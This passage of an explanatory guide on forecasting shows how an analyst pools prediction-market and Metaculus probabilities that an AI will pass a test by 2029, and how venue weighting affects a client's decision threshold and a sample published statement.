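The analyst can check whether that gap comes from slow updating. Suppose that a month earlier, just before a major model release, the exchanges averaged 30% and Metaculus was at 50%. The gap then was 20 points, or 0.85 in log-odds, which is the same log-odds gap as now. Both sides therefore reacted to the release by about the same amount, and neither number looks stale. Without a record of earlier matched questions, the analyst can't tell whether the gap comes from bias or from a difference in belief.

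Whether the gap matters to a client depends on the probability at which the client would act. The exchanges average 37%, and Manifold and Metaculus together average 52%. A client with a threshold of 25% would act on any of the four numbers, so the pooled figure is enough. A client with a threshold of 40% should act unless the exchanges deserve more than 80% of the weight. Equal weighting gives the exchanges 50% and volume weighting gives them 100%, so the client would act under the first method but not the second.

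For a client with a threshold of 45%, the decision changes when the exchanges' weight passes 47%. That is too close to an equal split for the client to decide from the pooled probability alone. The client needs either better evidence about the venues or a precaution that can be postponed.

### The published statement

The analyst could publish this:

> At 15:00 UTC on 4 December 2026, an equal-weight average of four forecasting venues gave about a 45% chance that an AI will pass this test by the end of 2029. The real-money exchanges were lower (Polymarket 34%, Kalshi 40%) than Manifold (46%) and Metaculus (58%). Ordinary interest rates and trading costs probably do not explain the gap between the exchanges and Metaculus. Using only the exchanges would lower the estimate to between 35% and 37%, so for anyone who would act at around 40%, the decision depends on how much they trust each kind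 of venue.

The result is rounded to 45% because several defensible choices in the table move it by half a point. In the statement, the 35% to 37% range applies to one choice of weights, because an error shared by all the venues could be much larger. For example, if every venue's log-odds were too low by 0.5, the right probability would be about 57%.

### What would change the statement most

Leaving out both Manifold and Metaculus would change the statement more than any of the analyst's other choices. The weight on Metaculus also matters. The other three venues average 40%, so every 10 percentage points of weight moved from them to Metaculus raises the estimate by 1.8 points. If Metaculus had half the weight and the other three split the rest equally, the estimate would be 49%.

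The most important fact to recheck is whether the Metaculus question uses the same test. If it uses an easier one, its 58% does not belong in the pool. Removing it would lower the estimate to 40% and eliminate the largest gap in the statement. For the Kurzweil bet, the Metaculus numbers for two differently worded tests were about 31 points apart, which is more than the 24-point range of quotes in the invented example (34% to 58%).

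News could make the statement out of date within weeks. When the main Manifold market on the Kurzweil bet stood at 52%, Manifold traders gave a 56% chance that it would go above 80% by the end of 2026. If both prices were right, the cases in which it reached 80% would account for at least 0.56 × 80, or 44.8, of the 52 percentage points. In the remaining 44% of cases, the chance of passing the test could average no more than about 16%. These traders apparently expected to be much more certain of the outcome soon, one way or the other.

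The 56% may be too high, because someone could make that market resolve Yes by briefly pushing the other price past 80%. A later listing, Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Reeves*, shows the main market at 54% with 985 traders, so it had hardly moved. The analyst should still check the prices on all four venues again after the next major model release and publish the new figures with a new date.
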